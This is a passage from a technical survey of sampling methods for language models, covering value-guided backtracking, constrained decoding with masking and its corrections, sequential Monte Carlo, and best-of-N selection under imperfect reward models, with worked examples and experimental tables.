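up to logarithmic factors. The probability of ending on a complete response is at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so the walk may need on the order of H restarts, for a total of about H³ steps. Making the walk linger on complete responses reduces the total to about H². A step requires either the values of all possible next tokens or, for longer steps such as sentences, a number of draws roughly proportional to the per-step coverage.

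Values that are wrong by a factor of two multiply the bound on the number of steps by 16, whatever the length of the response, and the user can still make the final error as small as they like. If the weights of complete responses are also estimates, the walk converges to the base model reweighted by those estimates. If the estimated weights are within a factor κ of the true weights, each response's probability is within a factor κ² of its target probability, whatever the response's length.

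Learned values rarely come with a guarantee for every prefix. A second theorem reaches a weaker conclusion but requires only that, at each length, the averages of V̂/V and V/V̂ over prefixes drawn from the target are at most 1 + ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over responses drawn from the target, VGB's probability of producing the response is at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times the target's. For H = 100, δ = 0.1 and perfect values, this bound allows the sampler to produce typical responses as little as 1/48,000 as often as the target does. That is still far better than a shortfall that grows exponentially with length, and if only the reward matters, drawing many outputs and keeping the best can compensate for it. The number of steps the proof requires grows as H⁵/δ⁴, which is about 10¹⁴ here, though Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to optimise the powers.

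The error in the values needs to be small on average over the target's prefixes, not just the base model's. In a counterexample, the base model writes H random bits. The target contains only responses whose first half is all zeros, and it gives about half of its probability to a single hidden continuation. The base model writes that first half with probability only 2^(−H/2), so the values after it can be useless while the average error over the base model's prefixes stays tiny. No sampler can use such values to find the hidden continuation. Regression on the base model's own completions, the standard way to learn values, controls the error on the base model's prefixes rather than the target's.

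When errors are bounded on average, sequential Monte Carlo has the stronger guarantee, since *Reject, Resample, Repeat* bounds the method's total variation distance from the target. Sequential Monte Carlo also extends all its particles in parallel, so it needs only about H rounds, while VGB takes about H² steps in sequence. The paper also connects the two methods by showing how to match a run of VGB with a run of a certain particle filter.

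### Experiments with backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues first tested VGB on the example with tokens a, b and c, using small networks trained on 500 to 10,000 completions. For lengths from 5 to 10, they drew ten samples per valid string and measured the KL divergence from the target. VGB had a lower divergence than a guided pass, and its advantage grew with length. The number of steps grew roughly as the square of the length when the values were well trained, as the theory predicts, but could grow considerably faster when they were poorly trained.

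On the task where the values depend on whether a count is odd or even, VGB was faster in clock time at finding a valid response after the early stages of training. If the network has not learned the value at ten positions, a guided pass guesses all ten correctly about once in 1,024 attempts, while VGB can delete a wrong guess one token later.

The balanced-brackets task used a small language model trained on strings of round and square brackets, with four times as many square ones as round ones. The test prompt was an unusual opening of 16 round brackets, which the model completed correctly only 2.8% of the time. None of the methods could check its final answer. Each produced 3,000 completions, and each step in the table adds or deletes one token, or evaluates one candidate token in the block methods:

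| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Guided pass | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Value-weighted choice among 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 544 | 69.3% | 132 |

Picking the highest-valued candidate at each token gives the most correct answers but very few different ones. VGB combines high accuracy with variety, but takes 23 times as many steps as a guided pass. If a checker is available, repeating the guided pass until it succeeds takes only about 29 steps per correct answer, so the reason to use VGB is then the distribution of its outputs.

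A second bracket experiment tested this distribution on 12 unusual prompts, with exact checks of the final answer. It measured error by comparing where the opening brackets fell with where they fall under the target distribution. VGB's error was lower than the guided pass's on all 12 prompts, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. Rejection sampling from the base model would have had no error apart from sampling noise. VGB needed about a third fewer steps on average (416 against 604), though rejection sampling was faster on two of the prompts. In theory, VGB has a large advantage for long responses, but responses of 16 brackets are too short to show it.

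The momentum version in the table tends to keep moving in the same direction, which cuts the number of steps by a factor of five, but its distribution was no better than the guided pass's. Momentum preserves the long-run proportions, so this is probably because the walk stops at the first complete response, which it now reaches after fewer corrections.

For a test on code, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. The table compares 1,000 valid test cases from each method with the target distribution, with standard errors in parentheses:

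| Measure | Guided pass | VGB |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the distribution of list lengths | 92.2 (6.6) | 69.8 (8.0) |
| Error in the distribution of data types | 0.014 (0.003) | 0.017 (0.002) |
| Share of distinct test cases | 37.0% (0.4) | 37.4% (0.3) |

Only the difference in list lengths is larger than the noise, at about two standard errors. VGB lost its advantage in accuracy when the value network received only the language model's internal state at the latest token, instead of an average over all the tokens written so far.

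VGB can also help without any training. In another experiment, the same model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", which it managed by itself in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The value of an acceptable prefix was set to a constant α raised to the number of tokens left. The walk then deletes a token with probability α/(α + a), where a is the total probability of the next tokens that the rule allows. With α = 0.3, it deletes 23% of the time when a is close to 1, and 86% of the time when a is 0.05. Masking cannot delete, so it has to continue even when the rule excludes nearly all the likely next tokens, and one of its sentences contained the word "hamburgars". Over a broad range of α, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from masking, and a larger language model gave them higher probability.

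### From counting to sampling

Sinclair and Jerrum introduced the walk in 1989 to connect two tasks in theoretical computer science: counting the solutions of a problem, such as the assignments that satisfy a logical formula, and drawing one of those solutions at random. Someone who can exactly count the solutions that extend each partial assignment can build a random solution one variable at a time. This procedure is a guided single pass with a uniform base model and a 0/1 weight, and the count for a partial assignment is its prefix value times the number of possible completions.

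Approximate counts cause the same problem as approximate values. In an earlier reduction by Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986), the errors accumulated from one variable to the next. Letting the walk undo its choices solved this, so even counts that are wrong by a constant factor give samples of any desired accuracy. Rohatgi and colleagues extended the walk to arbitrary base models and graded weights, and analyzed the case where errors are small only on average.

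In 2010, Hayes and Sinclair refined the walk so that about n² queries to the approximate counts are enough for solutions of length n. They asked whether fewer would be enough. In June 2026, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi proved in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least on the order of n²/log² n queries to get within total variation distance 1/10 of the target. This is true even for strings of 0s and 1s, with values that are correct within a constant factor and exact for complete strings. With exact values, n queries are enough, so using approximate values multiplies the number of queries needed by roughly n.

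The proof uses a target distribution that prefers one of the two possible first bits, say 60% to 40%, and an accurate sampler has to find out which. The approximate values of the two first bits are equal, so the sampler has to look further down the tree for evidence. The construction divides the rest of the string into about n/log n blocks. In each block, it lowers the weight of randomly chosen patterns, roughly a (log n)/n fraction of them, but only in strings that start with the less likely bit. Nearly every complete string with that first bit contains at least one such pattern, which is enough to produce the 60/40 split.

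A single query reveals very little about the hidden bit, because the bit changes the probability of seeing a low weight by only about (log n)/n, and low weights also occur for other reasons. Finding the bit is like detecting a coin whose bias is (log n)/n, which takes about n²/log² n tosses, the inverse square of the bias. The construction also gives most strings zero weight, so that an algorithm cannot test many blocks with one query to a long string.

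The bound applies to every algorithm that relies on such queries, including sequential Monte Carlo. That method can spread about n² queries over about n parallel rounds, but it cannot reduce their total number. The bound is a worst-case result for unrestricted targets, and the same paper shows that an algorithm can use fewer queries if it knows that the target belongs to a small enough class.

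## Constrained decoding: conditioning on a rule

A program can often tell that an unfinished response has already broken a format rule. For example, an SQL database query that begins with a closing bracket will never parse, whatever comes next. The target is still the base model conditioned on obeying the rule, but the sampler can discard a bad continuation immediately. The standard method, *masking*, sets the probability of every token that would break the rule to zero before each step and rescales the rest to add up to one.

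### How a parser finds the allowed tokens

A *finite automaton* is enough to enforce a simple format. It is a fixed set of states joined by arrows, each carrying some permitted symbols. Suppose the rule requires an object in JSON, a common data format, that looks like {"x": 12} with any whole number in place of 12. After the colon, the arrows carry only digits. After the first digit, they carry further digits or the closing brace. The sampler masks every token it can't spell by following arrows from the current state, draws one of the others, and moves to the state where that token's path ends.

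An automaton with a fixed number of states cannot match brackets nested to arbitrary depth. Programming languages therefore need a *context-free grammar*, whose rules can refer to themselves. For example, an expression may be a number or another expression in brackets. A parser for such a grammar also keeps a stack. In the construction in *Attention Meets Reachability*, the parser pushes a return address onto the stack when one rule calls another and removes it when the inner rule is complete, much as a computer does with function calls. A token is allowed if reading it leaves the parser in at least one configuration from which further text can lead to a valid response.

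Two grammars that accept the same strings give the same mask, but computing it can take much more work with one than with the other. For example, one grammar for strings of a's and b's might build them by adding one letter at a time, and another by joining any two shorter strings. A parser that tracks every possible parse does constant work per token with the first grammar, but with the second, its work at the t-th token grows as t².

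The model's tokens also rarely match the grammar's symbols. A token may hold half a keyword, or a bracket and the start of the next word, and the same string can often be split into tokens in several ways. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* addresses this mismatch with automata theory. Once the allowed tokens are known, masking works with any decoding method, including greedy decoding and beam search, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out. Masking needs the model's next-token probabilities, so users of a closed model can use it only if the provider runs it for them.

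Masking guarantees a valid response only if the model finishes the response within the token limit. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that keeps opening braces. Each new brace is legal because some longer text could close them all, but the output is invalid if the model reaches the token limit before closing them. For rules that a finite automaton can express, the paper uses a stricter mask. It works backwards from the end to find the states from which the automaton can still finish in the number of tokens left. The sampler then masks any token that leads to a state outside this set.

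### What masking does to the distribution

In the four-response example, a valid ending exists after both A and B, so masking doesn't change the first token's probabilities, and A comes first 90% of the time. Masking then forces x. The output is Ax 90% of the time and Bx 10%, whereas the target gives each 50%. Masking accounts for whether a valid ending exists, but not for how likely the base model is to write one.

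Let a₁, a₂, …, a_T be the *allowed mass* at each step, meaning the total probability that the base model gives to the allowed tokens. Masking divides by this mass at every step, so

masked(y) = p(y) / (a₁ · a₂ · … · a_T)

The target divides the probability of every valid response by the same number, Z. Masking therefore over-represents responses that passed through steps where the rule removed most of the probability. For Ax the formula gives 0.09/(1 × 0.1) = 0.9, and for Bx it gives 0.09/(1 × 0.9) = 0.1. Masking produces Ax so often because the base model rarely writes x after A.

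In terms of prefix values, masking replaces V(s) by 1 whenever s has any valid completion. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that a masked step matches the target only if all allowed tokens lead to equal prefix values. Otherwise, the KL divergence of that step from the target is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest of these values. In the example the ratio is 9, so the bound is 2.2 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.37. The paper's corresponding bound on total variation distance is above 1 here, which makes it useless. The largest possible distance for a ratio of Γ is (√Γ − 1)/(√Γ + 1), which is 0.5 for a ratio of 9. The distance in the example is 0.4.

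In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), Park, Wang and colleagues found the same effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, and without constraints it wrote one about 90% of the time. When they used masking to impose a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit string starting with 1, only 30% of outputs ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and the mask allowed both. After a starting 0, the only string the grammar allowed was 00000, which does not end in 1.

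### Learning how likely a valid ending is

Park and colleagues' correction, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), starts as plain masking and is updated using its own samples. It keeps an upper bound on the value of every prefix. For a prefix that hasn't appeared in an earlier sample, the bound is 1 if a valid completion exists and 0 otherwise. For a prefix that has, the bound is the average of the bounds one token later, weighted by the base model's next-token probabilities. The true values satisfy the same equation, so the bound never falls below the true value. Updating the bounds needs no extra model calls, because these probabilities were already computed during sampling. ASAp then draws the next sample in a guided single pass, using the bounds as prefix values.

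If the first sample in the four-response example is Ax, the bound for A falls from 1 to 0.1, while the bound for B stays at 1. The next sample then starts with A with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.1), or 47%. Once the method has also sampled Bx, both bounds and the sampler are exact. But if Bx comes first, only the bound for B falls, to 0.9, and the next sample starts with A 91% of the time, slightly more than under plain masking. So although the method eventually converges, an update can temporarily make it less accurate.

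ASAp can also be slow, because the sampler has to discover each error before it can remove it. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla et al., 2024) describes this as sampling without replacement. ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the lost probability. When errors are spread over many different strings, their number can grow exponentially with length, and ASAp does little better than rejection sampling. The paper proposes a compromise that accepts some distortion in return for less computation.

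Methods that generalise from one prefix to another avoid this problem. Özgü and colleagues train their correction on 1,000 unconstrained completions per grammar, which they replay through the parser. Their model takes the parser's state as input instead of the whole prefix, so what it learns from one prefix applies to every other prefix with the same state. The lexer's state matters too. In a grammar with the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor, the parser does not advance until the operator is complete, so its state alone would not show that the language model has already written "bv". However, the correction ignores everything in the prefix that the grammar doesn't track, such as what the user asked for. It may also have few valid completions to learn from. If the base model obeys a rule 0.4% of the time, only about four of the 1,000 completions will be valid.

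To look ahead, Dang and colleagues train a simpler model to imitate the language model. It is a *hidden Markov model*, which generates text by moving among a limited number of hidden states. This makes it feasible to sum over all continuations, because the future depends only on the hidden state and the state of the automaton. If the automaton is deterministic, meaning that each symbol leads from a state to exactly one next state, the sum gives the exact probability of a valid ending under the simpler model. On function calls, keyword-based sentences and SQL, they needed significantly fewer particles when they used these estimates to guide sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) than with plain masking. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) also estimates future validity, for systems that speed up generation by drafting several tokens ahead.

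### Checking a few tokens instead of all of them

A grammar lets software check the whole vocabulary at once. A rule that exists only as a program, such as a type checker or a simulator, may need a separate run for each of more than 100,000 tokens. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method that draws a token first and checks it afterwards. If the token fails, the method removes it from the distribution and draws again. The first token that passes has exactly the distribution that masking would give it.

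The average number of failures is the sum of pᵥ/(pᵥ + a) over the forbidden tokens v, where pᵥ is the token's probability and a is the allowed mass. A single forbidden token adds much to this sum only if its probability is close to or above the allowed mass. Suppose the allowed mass is 0.4, one forbidden token has probability 0.5, and 100,000 other forbidden tokens share the remaining 0.1. On average, the sampler then fails 0.8 times and makes fewer than two checks. On a task that required strings to match complicated patterns, the sampler reduced the time per string from 6.9 seconds to 0.13.

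The faster sampler no longer computes the allowed mass, which SMC needs to correct the distortion. When SMC proposes tokens by masking, it weights each particle at each step by that particle's allowed mass. In the running example, particles that start with A have weight 0.1 at the second step, and those that start with B have weight 0.9. SMC returns Ax 73% of the time with four particles and 54% of the time with 32.

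The estimate of the allowed mass only has to be correct on average. Lipkin and colleagues get one by continuing to draw, after the first token passes, until a second one does, without putting rejected tokens back. Each round ends when a token passes. If the tokens rejected in the first round have total probability ψ and the two rounds reject n tokens in all, the estimate is (1 − ψ)/(n + 1). After A, where only x is allowed, both rounds draw x immediately with probability 0.01, and the estimate is 1. With probability 0.09, only the second round rejects y, and the estimate is 1/2. With probability 0.9, the first round rejects y, and the estimate is 0.1/2 = 0.05. Weighted by these probabilities, the average is 0.01 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.1, the true allowed mass.

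They compared the methods on five tasks with Llama 3.1 8B models. The molecule column is a score for how drug-like the output is, and the others are shares of correct responses:

| Method | SQL | JSON | Goal inference | Molecules | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.0% | 68.3% | 3.2% | 0.150 | 57.0% |
| Masked distribution, one response | 56.9% | 78.1% | 18.0% | 0.568 | 99.3% |
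| Ten whole responses, invalid ones discarded | 60.0% | 84.5% | 20.5% | 0.539 | 78.1% |
| SMC with five particles | 60.8% | 90.3% | 52.8% | 0.568 | 99.0% |

SMC helps on the first three tasks, where the checker is incomplete and masking can run into a dead end. It does not help on the last two, molecules and patterns, where the checker allows a prefix only if it has a valid continuation. In the JSON task, a response also counts as correct if it satisfies the required schema, and five particles have more chances to do so than one. The table is therefore evidence that SMC helps a sampler recover from dead ends, but it is less informative about the subtler distortion among responses that are all valid. SMC took 10.5 seconds per JSON document, compared with 3.8 for a single masked response.

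Even very simple rules can lead to dead ends. If no word may exceed five letters, a model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and then have no sensible way to continue. The probability mass on allowed tokens then collapses, and resampling can replace that particle with one that has different earlier words.

### Combining grammars with semantic checks

A grammatical program may still crash. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) splits the rule into a part that is quick to check on every token and a slower part. The quick part, usually a grammar, goes into the mask. The result of the slower check multiplies the particles' weights, and this check can run less often, such as after each line of Python. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew,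 Tan and colleagues, 2023) earlier proposed SMC for constraints of this kind.

Loula and colleagues used ten particles in four domains:

| Domain | Slow check | Base model | SMC with both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a planning goal in formal notation | Simulate the given plan and compare the result | 6.3% | 41.9% |
| Molecules (drug-likeness) | Validate the partial molecule | 0.132 | 0.577 |
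| Python for data science | Run the partial program and look for errors | 21.3% | 40.7% |
| SQL | Check that columns belong to the queried tables | 53.1% | 62.0% |

The Python task used no grammar because its 70-billion-parameter model already wrote grammatical Python reliably. In the three domains other than SQL, a small model with SMC outperformed one more than eight times larger. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

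To find where the gains came from, Loula and colleagues added the components one at a time. The grammar helped wherever they used it. The slow checks gave large gains in three domains and a smaller one in SQL. Resampling partial responses improved accuracy everywhere except SQL, where it made no significant difference. Correcting the distortion from masking had only modest effects, and when added to the slow checks, it improved SQL but not goal inference or molecules. They conclude that masking may distort less in these domains than in ordinary prose. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better rule, which changes the target, and from finding responses that satisfy it.

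They also tested whether methods closer to the target are more accurate. For one representative problem in each domain, they ran each method 100 times and estimated its KL divergence from the target, up to a constant. Samplers that didn't correct for masking were significantly further from the target in all four domains. Resampling brought samplers closer for Python and goal inference. These differences broadly matched those in accuracy, but one problem per domain is a narrow basis for comparison.

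A second test used many problems and measured the correlation between a response's weight and its score. SMC with both checks had correlations of 0.79 for goal inference, 0.83 for molecules, 0.37 for Python and 0.81 for SQL. Weights from the grammar alone had correlations of 0.14, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.81, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resampling, because adding the slow check also changes the target. Importance sampling with both checks has the same target as SMC but reweights only at the end, and its correlations were 0.68, 0.57, 0.29 and 0.80. Resampling therefore made the weights more informative, most clearly for molecules.

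### A Markov chain over valid responses

In *fuzzing*, software testers look for bugs by feeding a program many unusual inputs, starting from a few seed files, and watching which parts of the code run. Good seeds differ from one another and are valid, since the program rejects invalid ones at once. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test files for the SQLite database engine. Only two of 500 unconstrained responses satisfied the grammar.

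Their sampler starts with a masked response, repeatedly proposes another and accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Every proposal comes from masking, so the chain can stop at any time with a valid response. In the simplest version, each proposal is an entirely new response. The base probabilities then cancel, and the chance of acceptance is

min(1, product of the allowed masses for the new response / the same product for the old one)

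In the four-response example, the chain at Ax proposes Bx 10% of the time and always accepts it. At Bx, it proposes Ax 90% of the time but accepts it only one time in nine, so it moves with probability 10% in either direction. The probability of Ax starts at 90% and falls to 54% after ten steps. Unlike with ASAp, the chain's distribution never moves further from the target, because a step that leaves the target unchanged cannot increase the total variation distance from it.

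Two other versions keep the beginning of the response and regenerate the rest with masking. One cuts at a random position, and the other prefers positions where the base model was uncertain. On program-synthesis problems taken from Park and colleagues, ten steps reduced the measured KL divergence relative to plain masking by a factor of 2.1 for random cuts, 2.4 for cuts at uncertain positions and 5.1 for complete restarts. The reductions relative to ASAp were even larger. The measured divergence is between the samples and the base model, because the target's probabilities are unknown. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues derive that it differs from the divergence from the target by a constant, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the factors.

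For the fuzzing test, each method supplied 100 seeds to a standard fuzzer, which ran for an hour in each of five trials. The table shows the share of the program's code branches that it reached:

| Source of seeds | SQLite | XML parser |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| ASAp | 29.9% | 11.1% |
| Chain of ten steps, cuts at uncertain positions | 33.7% | 12.8% |

Seeds from a tool that used the grammar without a language model reached fewer branches than seeds from masking, so the model's distribution carries useful information. But the evidence is mixed on whether matching the target more closely improves coverage. As a group, the chains came closer to the target than masking and ASAp did, and they reached more branches. Among the three chains, however, the ones closer to the target reached slightly fewer branches. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that regenerating part of a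 file produces variants that happen to suit a fuzzer. They tested one language model and two programs, with one prompt per program. ASAp was also at a disadvantage with 100 samples, which left it further from the target than plain masking on the SQLite task.

### Training under the mask

All these corrections take extra computation for every response. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) instead does the extra computation once, by training the model to work well under its mask. For each training input, the model writes three masked responses by sampling and one by beam search. A frozen copy of the base model scores the four responses, so training needs no correct answers. Training then raises the probability of responses that score above the others in the group.

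The score has two parts. The first is the average log-probability of the response's tokens under the base model *without* the mask. With the mask, a response that is very unlikely under the base model can still get a high probability if the rule leaves no alternative. The second measures how well the base model can reconstruct the input from the response. Without this second part, training tends to favour generic outputs that lose information.

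The experiments used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to translate English into sign-language glosses (a written notation for signs), classify scientific abstracts and extract names from text. With greedy decoding under the mask, the trained model beat the frozen one in all nine combinations of model size and task, by 9.8 points on average. On name extraction, though, the frozen 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.7 with beam search, compared with 78.7 for the trained model.

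For the smallest model, the comparison with sampling complicates the case for matching the target more closely. On glosses, greedy masking scored 33.9, importance sampling with ten responses 30.2 and SMC 23.6, while the trained model scored 55.4. On names, SMC and the trained model both scored about 58, compared with 43 for greedy masking. On abstracts, importance sampling scored highest at 44.2, compared with 40.0 for the trained model. These samplers also used additional scores for faithfulness to the input, and those scores, rather than the sampling, may have caused the poor result on glosses. Either way, the target retains the base model's mistakes, so conditioning on a grammar doesn't fix a weak model.

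Training suits a rule that stays fixed over many requests, because each new grammar requires a new training run. It also changes the model's distribution, and Tuccio and colleagues do not try to solve the original problem of sampling from the base model conditioned on the rule.

### Diffusion language models

Left-to-right masking does not work for *diffusion language models*, which start with a row of blanks and fill in several positions at once. At each step, the model predicts a distribution for every position and draws the tokens independently. If the rule requires a two-character number, "1." and ".1" are both valid, but independent draws can take the dot from each and produce "..", which is invalid.

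*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) shows that, because a step's prediction treats positions as independent, one can sample from it exactly, conditioned on any rule that a deterministic finite automaton can express. Suppose each of the two positions is "1" or "." with equal probability, and the rule excludes only "..". The sampler works backwards to find the chance of a valid ending, which is 1 after "1" and 1/2 after ".". Multiplying these values by the probabilities of the first character gives 1/2 and 1/4, so the sampler starts with "1" two thirds of the time. The three valid strings, "11", "1." and ".1", then each have the correct probability of 1/3. Left-to-right masking would give ".1" a probability of 1/2.

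This calculation needs only one number per position and automaton state, because the diffusion model's distributions for later tokens are fixed within a step. In an ordinary language model, they depend on all the earlier tokens, so the calculation isn't possible. The method is exact only within a step. After each step, the model keeps some tokens, blanks out the others and predicts again, and the method does not account for how likely those later predictions are to fit the rule. It therefore guarantees a valid response but not a sample from the diffusion model conditioned on the rule.

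Constrained decoding improved the 7-billion-parameter model Dream most on formats that it handled badly. On a benchmark of function calls from real users, accuracy with greedy decoding rose from 63.9% to 71.5% in JSON format and from 22.4% to 69.7% in Python format. With random sampling, unconstrained accuracy in JSON fell to 22.3%, and the constraint raised it to 69.0%. For SQL, greedy accuracy rose only from 52.7% to 53.0%. Accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 53.6% to 100%, but there the automaton accepts only correct equations that reach the required number, so the rule itself contains the solution.

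Going through the automaton one position at a time more than doubled the running time. Dang and Ermon reduced the overhead to 4% by repeatedly splitting the response in half and sampling the halves in parallel. Their method does not cover context-free grammars. For SQL, they used an automaton with about 10,000 states. It can accept the same string by several routes, so the sampler is biased towards strings with more routes.

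### When plain masking is enough

The total variation distance between masking and the target is at most 1 − Z, where Z is the share of the base model's responses that obey the rule unaided. This holds because the allowed mass is never above 1, so masking gives every valid response at least its base probability, which is Z times its target probability. If the base model follows the format 95% of the time, the probability of any event under masking is within five percentage points of its probability under the target. Rejection sampling would then be exact and take only 1.05 draws on average, so masking's main advantage in this case is that it never has to start again.

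The bound guarantees almost nothing when the base model rarely satisfies the rule. At the SQLite rate of 0.4%, it is 0.996. Masking can still be accurate if all allowed tokens lead to valid endings with similar probability, for instance when the only difficulty is a fixed header that every response must include. It is inaccurate when some allowed tokens lead to prefixes that the base model would rarely have completed correctly, as the opening 0 did in Park and colleagues' example.

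Whether the distortion matters also depends on what the user does with the output. Someone who needs one function call with the right arguments loses nothing if masking shifts probability from one correct call to another. The distortion does matter to a tester who wants varied seeds, or to anyone who uses the samples to estimate how often the model would choose one valid answer over another. It also matters for a single response if masking steers the model towards valid but wrong answers.

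Changing the prompt may help more than improving the sampler. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' prompt for SQLite files did not mention a timeout line that their grammar required, because they wanted to keep the prompt fixed while they varied the grammar. If the prompt had asked for the line, far more than two of the 500 files would probably have been valid. This would also have changed the base distribution and therefore the target distribution, but a user who wants the line in every file has little reason to prefer the original target.

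## Posterior inference with an imperfect reward model

When the weight comes from a classifier, a learned reward model or another language model acting as a judge, it can take intermediate values and is sometimes wrong. Even an exact sampler reproduces these errors.

β determines how much extra reward offsets a lower base-model probability. If one response's reward is one unit higher than another's, the target distribution gives them equal probability when the first is exp(1/β) times less likely under the base model. That factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.25.

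Some scores, such as a judge's marks from 1 to 10, have no natural β, but for others β = 1 has a natural meaning. If r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a reader would call y polite, the target at β = 1 is the distribution of base-model responses that readers call polite. Reward models trained on human comparisons usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer y to y′ with odds exp(r(y) − r(y′)). At β = 1, the ratio of two responses' weights equals these odds, though a user may want a stronger or weaker preference.

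### Higher scores, worse responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, one of which cites an invented source. The reward model scores the other two correctly but gives this one the highest score:

| Response | Base model | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Good | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Invented source | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0 |

This reward model misorders only 2% of random pairs of base-model responses. Stronger selection still ruins the output:

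| Sampler | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Best-of-13 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Best-of-256 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Exponential target, β = 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Exponential target, β = 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Exponential target, β = 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Exponential target, β = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

At first, selection mostly replaces ordinary responses with good ones. Once few ordinary responses remain, it mostly replaces good responses with ones that contain the invented source. The average score rises throughout, so it cannot be used to detect this change.

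More accurate sampling makes this worse. At β = 0.05, 73% of samples from the exact target include the invented source. Importance resampling with four draws approximates that target poorly, but its average quality is about the same as best-of-4's because four draws rarely include the invented source.

Khalaf and colleagues compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Choosing the highest score similarly favours responses whose scores exceed their quality. The resulting decline is usually called reward hacking or over-optimisation.

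### Inference-time pessimism

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses how far this can go. The paper defines the reward model's error, ε, as the root-mean-square difference between its score and the true reward over base-model responses. In the example, ε is 0.1 because the score is wrong by 1 for one response in a hundred.

No response is more than N times as likely under best-of-N as under the base model. If the reward model's average squared error is ε² under the base model, it is therefore at most Nε² under best-of-N, and the average error is at most √N · ε. In the example, this limit is 0.8 at N = 64, and the actual gap between score and quality is 0.47.

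The full bound compares best-of-N with any better distribution t. It depends on t's *average coverage* A, which is the average of t(y)/p(y) over responses drawn from t. (Whole-response coverage is the maximum of the same ratio.) For rewards between 0 and 1, once N is somewhat larger than A, best-of-N's average true reward falls short of t's by at most about

A/N + √N · ε

up to constants and logarithms. The first term falls with N because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second rises because more draws also include more responses with inflated scores. With the best N, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3) for a given A, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot do better in the worst case. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below √A · ε/4. At ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is ten times ε, so the difference can be large.

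Best-of-N reaches the √A · ε rate, up to a logarithm, if t's whole-response coverage is about as small as its average coverage. The right N is then roughly the coverage times log(1/ε). In the example, the distribution that always returns the good response has a coverage of 5, so this formula gives 11.5 draws, while the best number is 13.

To reach the optimal rate in general, Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a penalty on average coverage. They choose q to maximise

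(average score under q) − (β/2) · (average coverage of q − 1)

The reason for this penalty is that the average error under any q is at most √(average coverage of q) · ε, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The penalty therefore grows with the amount by which the scores could be misleading, a principle that reinforcement learning researchers call pessimism. The solution is

q(y) = p(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

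where λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to one. Above the cutoff, the weight grows in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially.

The sampler draws N responses and finds the λ for which their average weight is one. It then draws N more and applies rejection sampling using the weights with this λ. If it accepts none, it returns one further draw from the base model. For rewards between 0 and 1, the number of draws needed is roughly proportional to 1/β, whereas rejection sampling from the exponential target can need exp(1/β). At β = 0.05, 1/β is 20 and exp(1/β) is about 485 million.

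In the example, the best β for this rule is 0.128, which isn't comparable with a KL β. At that value, the cutoff is 0.2, which removes the ordinary response. The rule returns the good response 94% of the time and the one with the invented source 6% of the time, for an average quality of 0.75. Neither best-of-N nor the exponential target exceeds 0.67 at any setting.

For a fixed β, the guarantee holds no matter how large N becomes, but it offers little protection if β is too small. At β = 0.002, the rule always returns the invented source.

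Huang and colleagues point out that the exponential target can miss the optimal rate whatever the value of β. Jain and colleagues prove that it reaches this rate with β = ε/√A if the errors are Gaussian. Both results are consistent with the example, where the error is rare and large. In the example, ε/√A is 0.045, and with β set to this value the exponential target has an average quality of 0.15, while the pessimistic rule has 0.73.

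In their experiments, Huang and colleagues drew up to 8,192 responses per question and scored them with four reward models. For the language model Phi-3-Mini, each cell shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response, first for the pessimistic rule and then for best-of-N:

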